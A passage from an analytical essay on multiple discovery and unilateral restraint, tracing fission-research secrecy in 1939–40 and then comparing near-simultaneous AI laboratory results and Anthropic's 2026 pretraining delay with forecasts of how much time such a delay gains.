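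The calculation so far assumes that rivals don't react when one team holds back. The economist Jennifer Reinganum argued that a reasonable model has to let firms change their spending during a race, since a rival can beat them at any time. In the field of four, the three remaining teams would cancel the whole delay if each raised its hazard rate by a third, perhaps by hiring the people who had left. If each instead cut its rate by a quarter, the wait would be almost eleven months and the delay would be nearly five. In 1987 the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described an extreme case in which firms adjust the number of projects they run and, as a result, the pace of invention doesn't depend on the number of firms.

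Rivals may also be staying out only because someone else is ahead, as in the early days of protein crystallography. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses a race in which both firms would lose money if both kept going until the discovery. In such a race, even a tiny head start keeps the follower out. If the leader withdraws and the follower enters, the delay depends on how far behind the follower was.

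### Paris and New York in 1939

Once physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, they wanted to know whether the splitting released more neutrons. If it did, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee then in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs from letters and cables what happened when Szilard tried again.

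On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish on the subject if fission turned out to emit neutrons. In the letter as Weart describes it, Szilard was more tentative. He mentioned that steps against publication might be needed and promised a cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the Paris team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

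In mid-March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Two groups at Columbia had found the same thing. They worked on different floors of the same building, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Three teams therefore made the discovery independently, at most a few weeks apart.

The Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When he heard about the French report, he concluded there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons, which would decide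 whether a chain reaction could work. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, because they could read his results without revealing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold further papers, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Only the French had not agreed, and in the first week of April they gave their final answer: "my opinion is to publish now." On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Columbia papers came out as well.

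*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart gives a longer list of reasons. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the important neutrons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and expected a bomb to be many years away, if it ever came. He needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had thought up.

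The French and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment. In the model, the time gained when one team withdraws depends heavily on the number of teams. If each team needs two years on average, a withdrawal gains eight days when there are ten teams and a year when there are two. Columbia was already holding its papers back, so if the French had done the same, no one would have been about to publish. A third laboratory would have done the experiment eventually, but the Paris team had far more influence over the date than it believed.

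Historians disagree about how much the April paper mattered. Weart thinks it set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. But Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, find that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge by 1939. Harteck said after the war that research in Germany had been short of money, which would have been a reason to write to the army whatever the French did. The paper probably determined which week the letters went out, but without it someone might still have written them by September, when the war began.

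### The withheld papers of 1940

After the war started, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing for most of another year.

Szilard began with his own paper on chain reactions (Szilard 1940), which he sent to the *Physical Review* on 6 February 1940 with a letter explaining that someone should ask in Washington whether it could appear before it was published. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how graphite affects neutrons, and their result suggested that a reactor could use graphite. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go ahead in 1939, this time sided with Szilard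 and asked Fermi not to publish.

There was still no general rule. In June the *Physical Review* published a discovery from Berkeley that other physicists thought far too revealing, and protests came from as far away as Britain. The government had told physicists to organise any censorship themselves, and that month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read papers on fission before publication. Within weeks it controlled the publication of nearly everything American physicists wrote on the subject.

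Breit's committee also answered one of the objections that had defeated the 1939 pact. It promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit by keeping quiet, which makes delay much easier to accept. APS News (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the journal's editor, John Tate, sent for publication in March 1946. Two were on the discovery of plutonium, and the journal had received them in early 1941. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

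If withholding any paper changed the war, it was probably the one with the American graphite result. Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941, and his result counted against its use in Germany. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the German project's best-known physicist, blamed that measurement for the project's turn to heavy water. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have been different if the American figure had been published.

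Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. They went back to the German wartime reports and recalculated both sides' results. The American figure from 1940 was too favourable, almost certainly by mistake. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe ran much the same test within two weeks of each other, and neither could explain the result. American physicists got good enough graphite only after learning, in the winter of 1941–42, that a Pennsylvania company had an exceptionally pure raw material. Germany had nothing comparable, and its steel industry was short of the same kind of material. The German army reviewed the project in February 1942, judged that purer graphite was practically impossible to make and that the work would not decide the war, and handed the research over to a civilian ministry.

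If Park and colleagues are right, German physicists were held back by a shortage of materials that no publication could have fixed, and keeping the graphite paper secret gained little or no time. I find their case about the materials convincing, but it doesn't quite settle what effect publication would have had. A favourable American figure for graphite in the summer of 1940 would have given German physicists a reason to distrust Bothe's result and to look for impurities before the shortages got worse. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which had made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. That would not have been enough for a reactor, but it might have kept German physicists from ruling out graphite.

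The secrecy also kept Fermi's measurements from friendly scientists, including Joliot's colleagues, who escaped to England when France fell, and the British, who followed their lead in preferring heavy water.

### Flerov and the missing articles

Anyone who looked at the journals could see that they were publishing less new research. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

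Georgy Flerov, the Soviet physicist who guessed the reason for the silence, had published a discovery about fission in the *Physical Review* in 1940 with Konstantin Petrzhak. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, passes on a Soviet account that the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet physicists that secret work was under way. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* (a short article for the anniversary of Flerov's birth) dates his guess to 1942, when recent foreign journals reached him as an army lieutenant. It also describes the letter in which he urged Stalin to restart Soviet research.

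Secrecy therefore withheld results that would have helped Soviet physicists, who at first didn't seriously consider graphite either, but it also gave them a reason to start. In the model's terms, it reduced what rivals could borrow and may have increased their effort. A gradual decline in publications might have attracted less notice than a sudden stop.

Flerov's letter was only one influence on Stalin, and perhaps not a large one. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian explains that a spy sent Moscow a British report on the bomb in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. A note accompanying project director Igor Kurchatov's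 wartime letter to Beria credits both the scientists and the spies.

Spies had supplied the Soviet team with the American design, so the four years between the first American and Soviet tests are not a gap between independent teams, and they don't measure how much time the world would have gained if the Americans had held back. Soviet physicists were also short of uranium. Holloway points out that in August 1945 they didn't know where they would find enough of it. Kurchatov reckoned that one store of a hundred tons, which they discovered in Germany, had saved them a year on their first reactor.

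The American bomb also led the Soviet Union to put far more effort into its own. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the country's highest priority, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people. Without an American bomb, the Soviet one would probably have come well after 1949, unless Britain, which had decided in 1941 to build its own, had supplied the shock and the secrets instead.

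## Whether near-simultaneous advances at AI laboratories are multiples

AI companies now announce similar advances within months, days or even hours of one another. As with the first American and Soviet bombs, the dates alone don't show how long the later team would have needed on its own. Before calling two of these advances a multiple, we need to know whether the teams did the same thing and what the later team had learned from the earlier one.

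### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

A language model solves more mathematics problems if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long and useful chains. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned a reward. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released models they had trained in a similar way.

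| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI |
| Score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for American school students | 74% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Training method | Named, with no details | Published | Published |
| Model weights | Secret | Public | Secret |

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed that o1 relied mainly on reinforcement learning and that its scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI also printed several complete chains of thought, in which the model tries an idea, notices a mistake and goes back. But it didn't describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems, and it hid the full chains from o1's users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

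That is more than Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, but it left a lot to work out. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded every step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that neither had worked well. Its successful method was simpler. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program checks each final answer, and the training process compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

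advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. DeepSeek used this method on an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%.

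DeepSeek had already published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it can't have come from OpenAI's announcement. Flood Sung, a researcher who worked on Moonshot's k1.5, wrote afterwards that the company had known for over a year that long chains of thought were effective, but had put off the work because long outputs are expensive to produce, until o1 changed its priorities. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is fairly good evidence.

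R1 and k1.5 are still examples of fast following in relation to o1. Both teams had some of the pieces beforehand, but they finished their models knowing that the approach worked and roughly what it was. R1 and k1.5 look much more like a doublet when compared with each other. Both teams found they could do without tree search and graded steps, and neither could have learned this from the other's paper because they published on the same day.

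### Two gold medals on one examination

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 a gold medal required 35 points. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35, and Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for a version of its Gemini model. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which only a handful of the 630 human contestants solved.

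Google DeepMind could not have copied OpenAI's solutions, because the contest's graders already had its own answers. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The two-day gap is almost meaningless as a measure of how close the companies were. The contest takes place once a year, so any system that became good enough after July 2024 could not show it there until July 2025. One company could have reached that level ten months before the other, and they would still have announced gold-level scores in the same week. Google DeepMind had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, with systems that worked in a formal language and took up to three days per problem. In 2025 both companies' models wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits.

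It is also hard to say what the two companies had both discovered. The organisers already had solutions to the problems, so any discovery was a way to train a model that could solve them. Both companies mentioned reinforcement learning and a lot of computation while the model worked on a problem. Google DeepMind added that its model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and that it had given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. Neither company published enough to compare the methods in detail.

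Later that month, the start-up Harmonic also reported solving five problems, using formal proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got five solutions by having a model that was already on sale repeatedly check and revise its own work. So if the achievement is "an AI system that can solve five of the six problems", it is a multiple with a grade of at least three. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies invented the same method.

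### Two proofs in one afternoon

The determinant and the permanent are two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, but the only difference is still that some of the determinant's terms have minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

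Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI followed a few hours later. Both proofs came with versions verified by the proof checker Lean. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the exact times, which convert to 1.43 pm and 5.30 pm in San Francisco, 3 hours and 47 minutes apart.

The two companies proved slightly different things. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares their lower bounds, which are the least number of steps that any calculation of the permanent must take. Leaving out constants, for a table with *n* rows they are:

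- Anthropic: 2^((log *n*)^(4/3)), which equals *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3)
- OpenAI: 2^((log *n*)^(5/4)), which equals *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/4)

A method is quick if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. In both bounds the power grows with *n* and eventually passes any fixed value, so either bound is enough to prove Valiant's conjecture. When log *n* (base 2) is 4,096, for example, the power is 16 in Anthropic's bound and 8 in OpenAI's. Anthropic's bound is higher, but OpenAI's paper also covers calculations that only approximate the permanent, to any desired accuracy.

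Accounts differ on how similar the methods are. 新智元 describes two separate routes. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, finds some of the ideas alike but some key steps different. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar, because both papers use a kind of compression and then finish with diagonalization. Diagonalization means constructing something that differs in at least one place from every item on a list. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's argument splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen. It then settles one by diagonalization and the other by an argument about rank, a measure of how many independent parts an algebraic object has.

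Neither paper uses geometric complexity theory, which human researchers had developed since 2001 largely to attack this question. This shared omission is weak evidence that the two models are similar in approach, because mathematicians had already shown that one of the main hopes for the theory could not work, and any well-read researcher would have known it.

This case is a clearer example of the same discovery than many on Merton's list, since both companies settled the same yes-or-no question. The evidence for independence is also good. If OpenAI had simply reworked Anthropic's paper that afternoon, it would probably not have ended up with a lower bound and 440,000 lines of Lean, six times as many as Anthropic. News reports call the proofs independent outright, as does miho in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, but without access to the companies' records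 that is partly a guess. The companies did read each other's work. Anthropic's paper has more than a hundred references, and according to 新智元 one of them is an OpenAI manuscript.

The two companies released their results less than four hours apart, but the discoveries could have been hours or weeks apart, and either company could have been first. OpenAI says it had the result on 6 November, 17 days before it released anything, but it has shown no evidence for the date and leaves the question of priority to mathematicians. Anthropic hasn't given a date for its own discovery.

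### The same thing a month earlier

The companies had released another pair of results on Monday 26 October, when both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. The hypothesis held that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Much of computer science depended on it. OpenAI was first this time, and Anthropic's paper came later, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

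Two such coincidences within a month are hard to explain by chance. If the second company's result had been equally likely to come out on any of 30 days, one match would happen one time in 30, and two matches one time in 900. It is much more likely that each first release prompted the other company to respond. The second company might already have had a proof and published it once there was no advantage in waiting, much as Darwin did after Wallace wrote to him. Or it might have learned that a proof existed and set its models to find one.

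The news would have been more useful in October than in November. Most experts believed the exponential time hypothesis, so a team that heard it was false would have learned to look for a disproof. Nearly everyone already believed VP ≠ VNP, so a team would have learned only that a proof was within reach. Fortnow also notes that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis by that Wednesday. They were building on a published paper, but their speed shows how little time a skilled team now needs to produce its own version.

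Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, describes the October results as independent but gives no evidence beyond the two publications. Independence is plausible for those results and better supported for VP ≠ VNP. Timestamped records of the models' work from before the first release in each case would settle both.

### A discovery that someone had already shown to Claude

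CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that recognises and cuts the DNA of viruses, and biologists have turned it into a gene-editing tool. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make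 a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team has no access to them.

Both accounts could be true. Biologists have been finding relatives of CRISPR for more than a decade by scanning the public databases for unusual genes near familiar ones, and two teams doing this could easily come across the same system. In that case the discovery is a real multiple, and an especially informative one, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. It would resemble the rediscovery of Cavendish's results, except that it took far less time.

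If the Copenhagen material did influence the search, there was one discovery and one copy, even if nobody intended to copy. People can also pass on an idea without passing on a document. A biologist who has heard at a conference that a certain group of genes looks promising might tell the agents to start there. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need the instructions that people gave the agents, a log of the search, and the dates on which the Copenhagen team used Claude. The number of agents isn't evidence of independence, since 950 copies of one model following the same instructions are not 950 independent discoverers.

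On present evidence, the cases sort as follows:

| Case | Time between announcements | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| o1, then R1 and k1.5 | 130 days | Fast following |
| R1 and k1.5 | Same day | Probably a multiple, prompted by o1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2 days | A multiple as a score; unknown as a method |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Same day | Possibly a multiple |
| VP ≠ VNP | Under 4 hours | Very probably a multiple |
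| CRISPR-like system | Copenhagen's work was unpublished | Impossible to tell |

### What the laboratories have in common

As with Hall and Héroult, two laboratories that used shared sources can still count as independent, but their results are weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

Published research is the most important thing the laboratories share. Google published the transformer in 2017, researchers at several institutions published work on chains of thought from 2022, and DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method. After January 2025, any company with enough computing power could train a reasoning model from a public recipe. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP likewise drew on decades of human mathematics, and the oldest reference in Anthropic's paper is from 1918.

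Employees carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed. They change companies often, in part because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and that summer Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. These moves explain similarities among American companies much better than they explain DeepSeek. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

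AI laboratories have made similar advances using different chips. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design, OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, and DeepSeek used a version that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. All three benefited from the falling cost of computation, which made the same experiments affordable to them at about the same time.

Shared benchmarks make advances look more alike than they are. All three reasoning models in the first table have AIME scores because each company chose to report one, and companies report the tests that their rivals have made famous. Mathematicians' lists of open problems have the same effect, because every laboratory knows which conjectures would make headlines. A useful idea that improved none of the usual scores would not appear in a comparison like this one.

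The last common cause is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the underlying model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

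Distillation could account for some of R1's general ability. It is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 71%, because that jump came from training on problems with checkable answers and OpenAI had hidden the chains of thought most worth copying. It also cannot easily explain the VP ≠ VNP proofs. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and that OpenAI also used an internal model. Competitors could not query either model.

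### Discoverers that have read the same text

Hall and Héroult had both read Deville, but they had different teachers, libraries and lives. The leading models were trained on largely the same few trillion words, and several studies suggest that they produce similar ideas as a result.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, collecting 50 answers from each, and nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Across many such requests, the average similarity between answers from two different models was between 71% and 82%, on a scale where answers with the same meaning score close to 100%. Some of the paired models came from companies on different continents.

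Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, using standard creativity tests such as listing unusual uses for a household object. Different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

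These studies tested older models on metaphors and quiz questions, which are very different from complexity theory, and a model that searches for weeks with a proof checker has many chances to try less obvious approaches. But if the finding applies even partly to such research, it changes what a multiple means.

Suppose two laboratories each try the same long list of hard problems, and each solves 10% of them. The table shows what to expect if their successes are unrelated, partly related or identical.

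| Correlation between successes | At least one solves a problem | Both solve it | B can solve a problem that A has solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

As the models become more alike, multiples become more common and each laboratory becomes easier to replace, but the two laboratories together solve fewer problems. Similarity between models can therefore cause both frequent multiples and many discoveries that all the models miss. In the bottom row, every published success is a multiple. A historian who saw only those successes might conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though both laboratories failed on 90% of the problems on the list.

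Two models might tend to solve the same problems because they have similar ideas, or because some problems are easier, which would lead even very different minds to solve the same ones. To separate these causes, one could compare how often two models solve the same problems with how often a model and a human team do, and check whether the models' proofs resemble each other more than they resemble the human ones.

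### Results from one laboratory only

Several of the biggest results of autumn 2026 have only one announced discoverer. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proved the unique games conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, on 16 November, after 41 days of work.

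The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was less than three weeks old by early December, so it would be rash to call it a lasting singleton. Publication also removes most of the reason for a rival to finish its own attempt. Google's models may have been a week away from a proof or nowhere near one. The October release could be a much better test if Anthropic and Google disclosed which of the 372 problems their own models had already solved by 5 October. OpenAI's model had failed on more than 90% of the problems that people gave it, so a large overlap would be strong evidence that the laboratories succeed on the same ones.

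Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which we can see that a rival was trying and fell short. The fastest method for multiplying two tables of *n* rows takes roughly *n* to the power ω steps, and mathematicians had spent over fifty years lowering the known upper limit on ω. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch lists the latest results in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). In August 2026 Google DeepMind showed that ω is below 2.37117. In October OpenAI lowered the limit to 2.25, and in late November it proved that no method can do better.

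Ignoring constants, lowering the power from 2.37117 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps for a table with a million rows by a factor of about five. Google DeepMind was working on the same quantity only two months earlier and published a far smaller improvement. This counts against the idea that all the leading laboratories are at practically the same point on every problem, though it doesn't show that DeepMind would never have reached 2.25. OpenAI was also the only laboratory with the lower bound, which Gasarch had not thought of as a possibility.

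### How far behind the followers are

The individual cases people cite tend to be the memorable ones, so averages over many models are a useful check. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one index, then measures how long one group of models takes to match another group's score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best models with public weights were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

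These figures are hard to combine because they cover different models, and because Meta, an American company, made some of the strongest public models in the earlier years. Both lags are much shorter than the 32 years between the first aluminium made by electrolysis and a cheap process for making it, or the ten or so years between Parsons's turbine and its nearest substitutes. The lag can be similar for a particular skill. In November 2025, DeepSeek released a public model that reached gold level on that year's Olympiad problems, four months after models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so.

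A short lag between laboratories in benchmark scores is weak evidence of independent discovery, because followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and query its models. It is better evidence of how fast knowledge spreads. Benchmarks also miss some differences between models, because companies train for the tests they expect to report.

Public release dates can also make the followers look closer than they are. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI researchers saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough because it could solve school mathematics problems, and later described it as a forerunner of the work that led to o1. DeepSeek-R1 came four months after o1's public release but fourteen months after the first Reuters report. For most of those fourteen months DeepSeek had no announcement from OpenAI to learn from, and it closed the gap after the announcement.

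## What one AI laboratory achieves by holding back alone

If rival AI laboratories reach the same capabilities within months of one another, one laboratory's restraint seems to change almost nothing, because another will soon do what it declined to do. Anthropic has used similar reasoning in its own safety policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy's statement that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Yet in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was holding back in several ways at once, and a day later forecasters published an estimate of the time gained.

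### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the measures on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The main one was to postpone the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

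| Measure | What Anthropic stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The next model's pretraining run | Other research, using existing models |
| Pause in general release | Public access to new frontier models, until its filters against misuse improve | Use inside the company |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Using each new frontier model to make later models more capable | The same research with older models |

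Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, according to a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Alignment means, roughly, how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The security work is meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company has also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthens its monitoring.

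*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers could slow Anthropic more than a delayed training run would, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

Outsiders can't easily tell a delay from an ordinary gap in the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay gained no time. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and they might be able to check.

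### Two to three days

Eli Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses this model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

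Most of the six weeks disappears because research continues. A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the next model would speed up Anthropic's research by a fraction *g*. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 42*g* days of work at its old speed, and makes up that work at the new, faster speed. The delay is therefore

42*g* / (1 + *g*) days

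A delay of two and a half days corresponds to a *g* of about 6%. The delay would be 14 days if the next model sped up research by 50%, and 21 days if it doubled the speed.

Those larger values aren't absurd. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. But the calculation leaves out two things that shorten the delay. A run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic learned about training in the meantime, and the company can keep improving its existing models by reinforcement learning.

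The spare computing power matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the postponed run left Anthropic's other experiments with 20% more compute, research would go about 9% faster. Over six weeks, that would save nearly four days, more than the estimated delay. If Anthropic gave the spare compute to customers or safety research instead, this speedup would not occur.

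Tadepalli also argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company has also been increasing its compute. If that is right, keeping new models out of research for a while gains less than METR's figure suggests, and limiting research compute gains more.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", which is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Amodei was comparing them with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months, so a company could lose much of its lead by starting a model six weeks late. Lifland was estimating the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could do Anthropic considerable commercial harm and still postpone those capabilities very little.

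### Why a 14-day wait may gain more

In the same group's model, the shorter wait gains more time because it applies to every new frontier model instead of just one. When a company uses each model to help build the next, a wait at one step delays all the later steps.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the model. They looked at the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require, as well as Anthropic's own 14 days:

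| Wait | Lifland: AI research fully automated | Lifland: nearly all white-collar work automated | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months later | 3½–5 months later | 126 days later |

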